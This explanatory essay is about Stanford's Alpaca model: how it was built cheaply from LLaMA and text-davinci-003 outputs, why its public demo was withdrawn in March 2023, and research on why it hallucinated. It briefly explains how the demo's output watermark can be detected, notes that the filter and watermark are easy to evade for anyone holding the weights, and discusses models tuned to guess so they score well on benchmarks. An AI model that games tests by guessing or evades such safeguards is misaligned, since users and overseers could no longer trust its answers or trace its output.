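# Stanford's withdrawal of its Alpaca chatbot demo in March 2023

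## What was Alpaca, and how was it built for under $600?

On 13 March 2023, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released Alpaca, a small language model that follows written instructions, along with a web demo where anyone could ask it questions. About a week later the team took the demo down, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, while press reports attributed the decision to the model's false statements. The training data and code stayed online.

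A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts the next word. It writes longer passages by adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts (about seven billion of them in Alpaca's case), and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A model trained only to predict the next word is called a base model. Base models are awkward to use because the user has to supply text that the desired answer would naturally follow. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, published the day Alpaca came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) points out that a user who wants a poem about pandas does better to type "Here is a poem about pandas:" than to ask for one.

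The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If the examples pair instructions with suitable answers, the model learns to carry out requests. Tatsunori Hashimoto, the Stanford computer scientist who advised the project, explained in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that this training "modifies the model to prefer completions that follow instructions". Neither stage directly trains the model to be accurate. A base model learns which text is likely, and fine-tuning on examples teaches it what an answer looks like, so the finished model can still hallucinate, or present a false or unsupported statement as fact.

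### Closed models and a leaked one

Good instruction-following models already existed in early 2023, but companies owned them. Outside researchers could send questions to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, and read the replies, but they could not inspect its internals or retrain it. In *Alpaca*, their announcement, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues complained that such models still produced falsehoods, stereotypes and toxic language, and that academics could do little about it because no easily accessible model came close to text-davinci-003. They saw two obstacles for a laboratory on an academic budget: getting a strong base model and getting good examples of instructions with answers.

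Meta, the owner of Facebook, removed the first obstacle on 24 February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of base models in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) chose to train small models for longer than the standard advice of the day recommended. This made training more expensive, but a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The smallest, LLaMA 7B, was trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 13-billion version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, on most of the paper's benchmarks, and it ran on a single graphics processor.

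Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) says the company shared the model because restricted access had kept researchers from understanding these systems and fixing their faults, much the same reason Stanford would give for sharing Alpaca. But Meta licensed LLaMA only for non-commercial research and approved applicants case by case.

Meta soon lost that control. According to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023), someone leaked the model to the message board 4chan, after which anyone could download and modify it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive that the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days of the announcement. So by the time Stanford published its method for building Alpaca from LLaMA 7B, people whom Meta had never approved could follow it too.

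Many groups saw an opportunity in LLaMA. "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on," Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily. Touvron and colleagues at Meta had already used a little fine-tuning to raise the largest LLaMA's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.4% to 68.9%. They ran only one such experiment and left the rest for later work. Stanford released Alpaca seventeen days after Meta released LLaMA.

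### How a language model wrote the training examples

The second obstacle was getting the examples. Writing them by hand is slow and expensive, and people tend to think of the same few kinds of task. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had used a language model to do most of this work. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked answer. They then showed GPT-3, at that point a base model, eight instructions at a time and let it continue the list.

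Each new instruction then went through two more prompts. In the first, GPT-3 identified whether the instruction was a classification task, using 31 labelled instructions as a guide. In the second, it wrote an input, if the task needed one, and an answer. For classification tasks, GPT-3 tended to write inputs that mostly fit one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. So Wang and colleagues had it choose the label first for these tasks and then write an input to match. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances and cost around $600 at OpenAI's price of two cents per thousand tokens.

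Stanford kept the 175 seeds and simplified most of what came after them. The project's README file, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists five changes:

- text-davinci-003 replaced the base GPT-3 as the writer.
- A new prompt spelled out what the instructions should be like.
- The model wrote a whole batch of tasks at once.
- The team dropped the separate treatment of classification tasks.
- Each instruction got one worked instance, where Self-Instruct had aimed at two or three.

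The project published its generation script on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the account tatsu-lab. Each prompt the script builds starts by asking for twenty varied tasks in English, each one or two sentences long, with no repeated verbs if possible and nothing that needs pictures or sound. Three randomly chosen seed tasks follow, numbered one to three, with their answers. The prompt ends with the number four and the word "Instruction", and text-davinci-003 continues from there, writing an instruction, input and answer for each new task. The README describes this as generating 20 instructions at once, but one prompt could yield at most sixteen new tasks, because the seeds fill the first three places and the script stops the model when it reaches number 20.

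The saving came from this change because OpenAI charged for both input and output text, and Self-Instruct repeatedly sent a long block of worked examples. Its two further prompts for each of 52,445 instructions added up to more than 100,000 prompts. At sixteen tasks per prompt, Stanford could in principle have filled its whole dataset with about 3,250 prompts, plus however many it took to replace the tasks that the script threw away.

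The README calls the resulting cost "much lower", which is a little generous. Stanford's collection cost just under $500 for 52,002 examples, according to tatsu-lab's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, or about one cent each. Self-Instruct's $600 bought more worked instances, at roughly 0.7 cents each. Stanford's money mainly bought a better model to write the examples, with room for longer answers. Self-Instruct's answers averaged 19 words, while Stanford's prompt allowed up to 100.

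There was good reason to want a better model than GPT-3 to write the training examples. When a researcher on *Self-Instruct* checked 200 of GPT-3's examples by hand, only 58% had an acceptable answer, and only 54% were sound in every part. Wang and colleagues also had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers, and a model trained on the rewritten set did 10% better with human judges. Stanford in effect started from that result.

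For quality control, the script discards instructions of three words or fewer and those over 150 words, instructions that mention images, maps, music and the like, and any worded too similarly to an instruction already in the pool. None of these filters checks whether an answer is true. The team's prompt required the output to be an "appropriate response" of under 100 words, but did not ask for it to be true.

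*Generating the prompts for experiments*, a notebook from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, includes one example that got through, in a random sample from the public dataset. The example has all three parts that an example can have. The instruction asks for a pair of words that sound alike but differ in meaning, to contrast with a given word. The input is "Light", and text-davinci-003 wrote the output, "Bright and Dim."

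"Bright" rhymes with "light" but means nearly the same thing, and "dim" sounds like neither. The other four examples that the notebook prints in full are more sensible; one is a competent paragraph on the engineering design process. Still, *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) lists hallucinations, wrong answers and empty outputs among the dataset's known problems. It also describes a later project that filtered the 52,000 examples down to 9,000 and then to 1,000.

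### Three hours on eight processors

The team then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on this data. Each example went into a fixed template: a line of explanation, the instruction under a heading, an input under its own heading (in about 40% of examples), and finally the heading "Response". Training adjusted the model's weights so that it became more likely to produce the answer text-davinci-003 had given. The demo later put visitors' questions into the same template so that they matched the format used in training.

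The settings in the README on ecosyste.ms are enough to work out how much training this was. The program adjusted the weights once for every batch of 128 examples, and went through the full set three times (three "epochs"):

52,002 ÷ 128 ≈ 406 adjustments per epoch, and 406 × 3 ≈ 1,200 in all.

That took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia data-centre processors sold for this kind of work, or 24 processor-hours. Taori and colleagues said it cost under $100 with most cloud providers, which is at most about $4.17 per processor-hour. With the $500 for the data, the total was the "under $600" reported in headlines.

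Meta had already used 82,432 processor-hours on the same type of chip to train LLaMA 7B, about 3,400 times as many as Stanford's 24. At Stanford's maximum rate, that would cost about $340,000 for only the smallest of the four LLaMA models. The $600 also leaves out the time of five doctoral students and three faculty members, and whatever OpenAI spent on text-davinci-003.

The $600 covered only the last step, because two large companies had already paid for the earlier ones. "I think much of the observed performance of Alpaca comes from LLaMA," Hashimoto wrote to The Stanford Daily, and he called the base model "still a key bottleneck". But anyone who wanted to repeat the exercise had to pay only for the last step, and once Stanford had put the examples online, that meant just the $100 for processors. A second team could then get a model that performed about as well as text-davinci-003 in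 Stanford's own small comparison.

### What the recipe left out

By OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, its staff helped train its instruction-following models by writing demonstrations of good behaviour and ranking several of a model's outputs against one another. OpenAI then used those judgements for fine-tuning. The Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* states that the Alpaca models had no fine-tuning with human feedback and were not for use in production systems. In the README, the team wrote that it had "not yet fine-tuned the Alpaca model to be safe and harmless". Any caution Alpaca showed must have come from LLaMA's training text or from the answers it was copying.

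Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research for three reasons. Alpaca was built on LLaMA and inherited its non-commercial licence. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated all the examples, and OpenAI's terms forbade customers from developing competing models. The team also had not designed adequate safety measures.

On the day of Alpaca's release, OpenAI's terms prohibited using the service to develop "foundation models or other large scale models that compete with OpenAI", as Willison noted. In the version dated the next day, OpenAI (2023) told customers not to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The newer wording fits Alpaca better, since it refers to output and drops the condition about scale. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called such a restriction "a legal prospect that's never been tested". OpenAI evidently thought it worth having,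 because it kept a similar clause in its later *Business terms*.

Stanford's documents give three different licences for the Alpaca dataset. The README's licence allows only non-commercial use. The datasheet lists ODC-By, which has no such limit, but the datasheet also warns against commercial use that competes with OpenAI. The model card lists Apache 2.0 for both code and data. The announcement's title also changed. Willison recorded it on 13 March as "A Strong Open-Source Instruction-Following Model", but the page now has "Replicable" in place of "Open-Source".

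LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms would have kept Alpaca out of commercial products regardless of its behavior. The missing safety measures were a separate problem that mattered just as much when the model was free. Stanford said in its announcement that Alpaca was not ready for general use, but invited readers to try it in a public demo.

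## Why did Stanford take the demo down?

Visitors to the demo typed an instruction and read Alpaca's reply. On launch day, Willison copied out an example in which the user asks for an email congratulating newly admitted Stanford students. Alpaca writes a cheerful one and signs it "Your Name".

Taori and colleagues put the demo online partly to show their work and partly to get help testing it. In a small blind comparison, the five student authors had preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They acknowledged that this test may have lacked scale and variety, so they asked visitors to try the model and report any failures through the demo page. The README that Stanford published with the code also describes the demo as a way to evaluate Alpaca "on a broader audience".

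### The filter, the terms and the watermark

Taori and colleagues warned in the announcement that a public demo could spread harmful content and make spam, fraud and disinformation easier to produce. To reduce these risks, they used OpenAI's moderation service to filter out text that counted as harmful under OpenAI's usage policies. The terms of use limited visitors to non-commercial purposes that LLaMA's licence allowed. The team also watermarked everything Alpaca wrote so that others might recognise it later.

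Only the filter could keep a harmful answer from reaching the visitor. Alpaca had no safety training, the terms of use worked only if people obeyed them, and the watermark was useful only after the visitor had the text.

The watermark came from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which describes a way to hide a signal in a model's choice of words. Before the model picks each token, a random number generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The previous token sets the generator's starting point, so the same token always produces the same split. The program then raises the scores of the green tokens. The model usually picks a green token when several continuations are about equally good, but when only one makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it picks that one whatever its colour.

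A reader sees ordinary prose. But anyone who knows the splitting rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without needing the model. A person who writes without knowing the rule will hit green about half the time. The detection score, z, measures how far a text of T tokens exceeds that:

z = (green tokens − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated watermarked passages of 200 tokens with a small Meta model. Chance alone would make 100 of those tokens green, and the actual average was 159.5:

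z = (159.5 − 100) ÷ (√200/2) ≈ 59.5 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 8.4

They treated any score above 4 as a detection. Unwatermarked text would score that high about three times in 100,000, while 98.4% of the watermarked passages did. Short answers are much harder to detect. A reply of 15 tokens can score at most √15, or about 3.9, even if every token is green, so many one-sentence answers to factual questions would have gone undetected.

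Taori and colleagues conceded that people could get around both the filter and the watermark once they had the weights or had trained their own model. They hoped that using these measures anyway would encourage other laboratories to do the same.

### When the demo ended

The Stanford Daily reported on 2 April that the researchers had shut down the demo on 21 March, "less than a week after its initial release". Those two statements conflict, because the demo was released on 13 March, eight days before 21 March.

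The one earlier trace is in *Could you train a ChatGPT-beating model for $85,000* (2023), a blog post Willison published on the afternoon of 17 March. Willison originally told readers there that they could try the demo, but later inserted an undated "update: no you can't" and quoted the notice "Our live demo is suspended until further notice". That notice is near the top of Stanford's README, though a few paragraphs below it the README still says that the team has "chosen to host a live demo".

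The demo was probably still running on 17 March, or at least Willison thought so. If The Stanford Daily was right about "less than a week", it was offline by 19 March. Both of the newspaper's statements could be true if Stanford suspended the demo within the first week and decided on 21 March to end it for good. The wording is consistent with this, because "suspended until further notice" sounds temporary, while the update on Stanford's announcement calls the demo "disabled". But this is a guess, and the exact day the demo went offline is unknown. Stanford did not date its update, and a later version of the README, from after Stanford had added code for recovering Alpaca's weights, still describes the demo as suspended.

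### Stanford's stated reasons

In their brief update, Taori and colleagues wrote that the demo's original goal was "to disseminate our research in an accessible way" and that they felt they had "mostly achieved this goal". They took it down "given the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters", and did not mention hallucinations.

When journalists asked for more, a spokesperson for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence gave the same statement to The Register, a technology news site, and CRFM gave it to AI Business, a trade publication. The Stanford Daily also received written comments from Hashimoto but printed none about why the demo ended.

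The goal in this statement is narrower than the ones Stanford gave at launch. A week of heavy publicity could well have achieved the goal of making the research accessible. The team did not say in the update whether it had also collected enough reports of failures to evaluate the model better.

The complaint about cost is plausible, even for such a cheap model. Fine-tuning happens once, but a demo needs a processor for as long as it stays online. Willison used a rule of thumb of $1 an hour for an A100, and Stanford's training run had cost at most about $4.17 an hour for each one. At those rates, a single A100 would cost roughly $190 to $800 for eight days and $8,800 to $36,500 for a year. The upper figure for eight days is more than the cost of building Alpaca. A busy demo might have needed several processors, and nobody outside the project seems to know how many Stanford used.

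### How hallucination became the reported cause

Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* put hallucinations first in its headline and listed them in the article as a reason, along with costs and safety concerns. Gizmodo then quoted Stanford's statement and conceded, "There's no word about exactly what went wrong." Even "rising" was Gizmodo's addition, since Stanford had not said that its hosting costs were going up.

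AI Business' *That Was Fast* was more definite, reporting that Alpaca had hallucinated "to the point where the team opted to take the model down". But it then printed a statement from CRFM that gave only costs and filters as reasons. The article's subheading gave the same two reasons, although the headline above it blamed hallucination. The article also said that Stanford had attributed the hallucinations to Alpaca's size. The announcement contains no such explanation, which is another reason to be wary of this account.

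In TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns*, Cal Jeffrey wrote that Stanford took the chatbot offline "after it started having 'hallucinations'". But Alpaca had hallucinated from the beginning, and Stanford's announcement of Alpaca included an example of it naming the wrong capital for Tanzania. Jeffrey took the remark about content filters as code for "the internet ruined our model", and compared Alpaca to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016. Nothing in Stanford's documents suggests that visitors' messages altered Alpaca's weights, though visitors may have asked for things that the filter failed to catch.

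Other reports were more careful. *Stanford Closes Meta LLaMA-Based Alpaca Generative AI Demo* (2023), on the trade site Voicebot, gave safety and cost as the reasons and mentioned that Stanford had acknowledged hallucination at launch. Futurism, another technology site, also gave cost and safety as the main reasons. It guessed that hallucination was involved, but noted that the researchers had not said exactly how Alpaca misbehaved in public. Futurism then stated this guess as fact in a one-line update to an older story, writing that Stanford had pulled the project over concerns "including its penchant for producing misinformation".

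These reports are weak evidence that hallucination was the cause, because they relied on the same statement from Stanford. Gizmodo, Jeffrey and Futurism took it from The Register, and AI Business received it directly. None of them quoted anyone at Stanford saying that false answers had ended the demo. The idea probably came from the launch announcement, where Taori and colleagues wrote that hallucination "seems to be a common failure mode for Alpaca". Jeffrey and Futurism both quoted that passage. Reporters knew that the model made things up and that Stanford had withdrawn it partly over safety, so it was natural to connect the two.

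U.S. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley repeated the claim in a letter to Meta dated 6 June 2023, writing that Stanford's chatbot was taken down for "providing incorrect information and troubling responses". Their footnote cites the Gizmodo article. The senators left out both the hosting costs, which were in that article's headline, and Gizmodo's admission that nobody had said what went wrong.

Their argument was mainly about the leak of LLaMA, and Alpaca was a small part of it. They wrote that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can update it and respond to abuse, while an open model, once released, stays available to anyone who wants to use it for fraud or other crimes. As an example, they said ChatGPT would refuse to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, but LLaMA would write it. They granted that open access lets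 more people find and fix vulnerabilities and could keep a few companies from dominating the field. They also asked Meta whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an online service or a restricted environment of its own.

The demo supports the first half of this argument, whatever the reason for its removal. Stanford controlled the page, so it could shut off access to that copy of the model as soon as it saw a problem. It could not control the data and code that others had already downloaded.

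### Harmful answers or false ones?

Stanford's reference to "the inadequacies of our content filters" suggests that the main problem was harmful output rather than false answers. A filter for categories such as hate or self-harm does not check facts, so even a perfect one would let through an answer that named the wrong capital city.

The sequence of events also fits this reading. The team knew before launch that Alpaca often hallucinated, published an example, and opened the demo anyway. It also knew that Alpaca could be toxic, but it had a filter for that, and it could learn how well the filter worked in public use only by running the demo. The team had no comparable safeguard against false answers, so a week of use could not have shown that such a safeguard was inadequate.

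The senators' example suggests that such a filter could miss harmful messages that contain nothing hateful or violent, such as a note supposedly from a son asking for money. The harm depends on who sends the note, which is hard to detect from the text alone. But the senators were describing LLaMA, and it is unknown whether visitors asked Alpaca for anything similar. "Inadequacies" could also mean that the filter blocked too many harmless answers, although that would be a strange reason to close the demo rather than loosen the filter.

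Some text is both harmful and false. The announcement shows Alpaca writing a persuasive case for 42 as the best "seed", the number that initializes the randomness in training a model. Futurism described this as misinformation produced "without resistance". It differs from a hallucination because the user had asked for the false claim. Taori and colleagues had listed disinformation among the demo's risks, so they may have wanted their filter to stop text like this. If so, the reports that blamed misinformation were more accurate than those that blamed hallucination.

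Hallucination may still have influenced the decision. The Voicebot article compares Alpaca to Galactica, a Meta model for writing academic papers. Meta withdrew Galactica's public demo in November 2022 after three days, when people ridiculed its nonsensical essays. Stanford's researchers probably knew about this, and they may not have wanted a page with the university's name on it to keep giving confident wrong answers. That would have added to their concerns about hosting costs and the filter. But no one from the project is on record as saying that hallucination was a reason. Stanford is not known to have released the demo's logs, traffic figures, bills or visitors' failure reports, and without them it is hard to tell how much false answers influenced the decision.

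## How often did Alpaca make things up, and why?

Alpaca's launch announcement gives no figure for how often the model hallucinated. Taori and colleagues wrote only that hallucination seemed common, "even compared to text-davinci-003". In their one example, Alpaca gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, an error that someone who didn't know the capital would probably have believed. Dar es Salaam is the country's largest city and was its capital until Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

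Yet Alpaca had tied with text-davinci-003 in Stanford's blind test, which seems hard to square with more frequent hallucination.

### What the 90 to 89 result can show

Alpaca won 90 of the 179 comparisons. With that many, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 179) ≈ 0.073,

or about seven percentage points either way, so Alpaca's true win rate could be anywhere from 43% to 58%. Even that is optimistic. The formula assumes 179 independent judgements, and these came from five people who had built one of the two models.

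More comparisons would have narrowed the margin of error but not made the test better at catching false statements. The instructions came from the Self-Instruct project's evaluation set, which covers tasks such as email writing, social media and productivity tools. A congratulatory email, for example, contains few facts to get wrong. When an answer does make a factual claim, a rater has to look it up, and the announcement does not mention anyone doing so. Alpaca could easily tie with another model on rater preference and still make more things up.

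### Checking biographies one fact at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) came closest to measuring how often Alpaca made things up, in *FACTSCORE*. They had language models write short biographies, split each biography into single-fact statements, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. A model's FActScore is the average of that share across its biographies, excluding refusals. They scored single facts rather than whole sentences because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported claims, as about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did.

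Min and colleagues first paid people about $4 per biography to check the claims. For a sample of 183 people, text-davinci-003 (which they call InstructGPT) scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. To cover more models, they automated the work. Text-davinci-003 split each biography into separate claims, a search program fetched passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and another model labeled each claim true or false. They ran this process on biographies of 500 other people, doing the labeling once with ChatGPT and once with a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B paired with a second program. With the pair, a claim counted as true only if both programs labeled it true.

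Their README, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, gives the exact scores. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) later rescored most of the same biographies using only openly available models.

| Model | Score, ChatGPT as judge | Score, LLaMA-based judge | Score, Lage and Ostermann | Facts per biography | Biographies attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 39.7% | 36.5% | not scored | 17.4 | 100% |
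| Alpaca 13B | 47.7% | 40.3% | 30.0% | 16.6 | 100% |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 17.1 | 100% |
| text-davinci-003 | 52.8% | 41.7% | 35.9% | 27.7 | 99.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9% | 36.9% | 29.1% | 45.6 | 91.0% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% | 37.0 | 84.2% |

Wikipedia supported about 40% of the claims in Alpaca 7B's biographies. The biographies averaged 17.4 claims, about ten of them unsupported, and Alpaca never abstained. Text-davinci-003 made more unsupported claims per biography, about 13, but only because it wrote more. It also made about 15 supported claims, compared with Alpaca's seven.

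Both judges' scores support Stanford's statement that Alpaca hallucinated more than text-davinci-003, but the gap is 13 points with ChatGPT as judge and only five with the LLaMA-based one. The smaller figure may be more reliable, because on the 183 biographies that people had also checked, ChatGPT scored text-davinci-003 five points too high, while the LLaMA-based judge was within 1.4 points of the human score. But Min and colleagues did not have people check any of Alpaca's biographies, so neither judge's error on Alpaca is known.

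The 40% also needs some care, because an unsupported claim is not always false. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found that three were true. The task was also hard because they deliberately included obscure people as well as famous ones. ChatGPT's score in the human-checked sample fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Someone who used the Alpaca demo to draft emails would have seen far fewer false statements than someone who asked it about minor historical figures.

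These weights also may not have been the ones that ran the demo. Min and colleagues thank Yizhong Wang, lead author of *Self-Instruct*, for supplying their Alpaca models. A copy made with Stanford's public recipe should behave much like the original, but nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

### A small base model

The table suggests that much of the problem lay in LLaMA 7B. If Wang used the same examples for all three Alpacas, as seems likely, they differ only in the size of the base model, and the score rises from 39.7% to 47.7% to 55.6% as the base gets larger. Alpaca 65B beats text-davinci-003 with both judges, which would be odd if errors in the training examples were the main reason for Alpaca's low score.

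It is less obvious why a model that has stored fewer facts should produce false ones instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible falsehoods. A base model can sort the pile, because it assigns every statement a probability: call the likely ones true and the unlikely ones false. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

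error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. For birthdays it is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after ordinary training. If both terms are negligible and a model missorts 10% of the pile, at least 20% of what it writes will be false.

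Sorting fails when there is no pattern to learn. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only learn the birthday if it appears in the training text, preferably more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Sorting also fails when a model is a poor fit for the pattern, which is presumably a bigger problem for LLaMA 7B than for LLaMA 65B. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be terrible at predicting ordinary text, which is what training rewards.

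### Copying a better model's style

Training on text-davinci-003's output might have made up for Alpaca's weak base model if Alpaca had picked up text-davinci-003's knowledge as well as its manner. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether this kind of imitation works in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

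However, training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT lowered its scores on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter version from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Using a larger base model improved scores, but adding more imitation data did not.

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's way of writing. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator's answer about two machine learning methods had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but Gudibande and colleagues judged it completely inaccurate.

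These were imitations of ChatGPT, so the numbers do not transfer to Alpaca. I would also be careful with the fall from 17 to 10.

The test counts only exact matches, so a correct answer inside a chatty sentence can lose the point. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training clashes with this style of test. When they trained LLaMA 7B on 6,000 short questions and answers written by ChatGPT, its score rose to 22, though part of that gain may come from learning the format. The safer conclusion is that broad imitation added no measurable knowledge but made the answers sound much better informed.

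That would explain how Alpaca could tie with text-davinci-003 in Stanford's test. Taori and colleagues noticed the copying too. Like the model it had learned from, Alpaca typically gave shorter answers than ChatGPT.

### A teacher that rarely abstained

Text-davinci-003 was itself unreliable. In the human-checked biographies, more than half of its claims were unsupported or irrelevant. It also attempted 99.5% of those biographies, probably because OpenAI had not trained it to abstain, as Min and colleagues note. Stanford's filters did not check whether text-davinci-003's answers were true.

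Vicuna 7B's developers also started from LLaMA 7B, but they fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT declined to write roughly 16% of the 500 biographies, Vicuna declined 9%, and Alpaca declined none. Yet Vicuna and Alpaca scored within a point of each other with either judge. A model's tendency to decline seems to have come from the model that generated its training data, and its accuracy mostly from the base model. The comparison is a little unfair to Vicuna because it wrote more than twice as many facts per biography, and in the systems that people checked, later facts were less accurate than earlier ones.

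### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Text-davinci-003's answers must have included some facts that LLaMA 7B had never learned. Several researchers had suspected that training a model to state such facts teaches it to make claims without basis. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They had the base model answer each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. Then they fine-tuned the model on training sets with different proportions of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

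When half the facts in the fine-tuning data were unknown to the model, its accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 epochs. When all of them were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. By then the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and most of the damage came only after it had memorised them. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, after five to ten epochs, the unknown facts did almost no harm.

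Stanford trained Alpaca for three epochs, which suggests this effect was modest, although epochs are not strictly comparable between models. More direct evidence comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model, on 15,000 of Alpaca's training examples and tracked its accuracy on facts it had learned before fine-tuning. Accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below its starting level. When they updated only the model's attention layers, which prevented it from learning many new facts, accuracy ended 4.3 points above its starting level.

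A loss of 2.6 points is small compared with the gap of 24 to 32 points between Alpaca 7B and ChatGPT on biographies. Unfamiliar facts therefore look like a minor cause, though the comparison is rough because the tests and models differ.

Researchers also disagree about how the damage happens. Gekhman and colleagues found that it spread to unrelated kinds of questions, and took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving ungrounded answers. Kaplan and colleagues think new facts mostly overwrite similar old ones. They taught a model which countries a million invented places were in. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names, such as "Bergadena", resembled real ones, but by no more than four when they were random strings of characters. A general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases.

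This is good evidence about forgetting, but forgetting is only part of Alpaca's problem. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Many of Alpaca's invented biographical details were probably about people LLaMA 7B had never learned much about, and a learned habit of always answering could still be a major cause of those errors. Even the cause of the Tanzania error is hard to determine, because Stanford did not report what LLaMA 7B or text-davinci-003 gave as the capital.

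### Tests that reward guessing

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The model then attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and didn't answer 41. The ordinary model, at its best, got 43 right and 57 wrong.

Most people would prefer the model that abstains, but a typical benchmark would rank it lower, 36 to 43. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucination persists. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost a point, the average would be 2p − 1, and guessing would raise the score only when the model was more likely right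 than wrong. Developers who tune their models to do well on the usual tests therefore end up with models that guess when unsure. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a much larger Chinese model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

This argument explains Alpaca less well than it explains later models. Stanford trained Alpaca on a fixed set of answers and did not tune it further to raise a test score. At most, Alpaca inherited the habit from text-davinci-003.

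### Comparing Alpaca with newer models

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes a "hallucination rate" for newer models, based on a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience.

The Artificial Analysis rate isn't directly comparable to the 60% of Alpaca's claims that Wikipedia did not support, because the two percentages have different denominators. FActScore is calculated from all the claims a model makes, leaving out any biographies the model declines to write. Artificial Analysis leaves out the correct answers and measures how often the model guessed on the rest.

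Artificial Analysis calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing its wrong answers by the total of its wrong answers and refusals. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten wrongly therefore has a rate of 100%. A model that gets ten right, nine wrong and declines 81 has a rate of 10%, even though only 53% of its answers are true, compared with 90% of the first model's. Alpaca attempted all 500 biographies, and if it also attempted every question in AA-Omniscience, its rate would be 100% unless it got every question right.

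The tasks also differ, since a biography contains many claims and a short factual question calls for one. To compare the models fairly, someone would have to run Alpaca on AA-Omniscience, or test newer models on the same 500 biographies with the same judge.

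## What did removing the demo change while the recipe stayed public?

After Stanford closed the demo, anyone with a copy of LLaMA 7B and about $100 could still make their own Alpaca. Taori and colleagues had planned for this. In the launch announcement, they discussed the risks of the release in five paragraphs and treated the demo and the recipe as separate problems.

### Stanford's case for releasing the recipe

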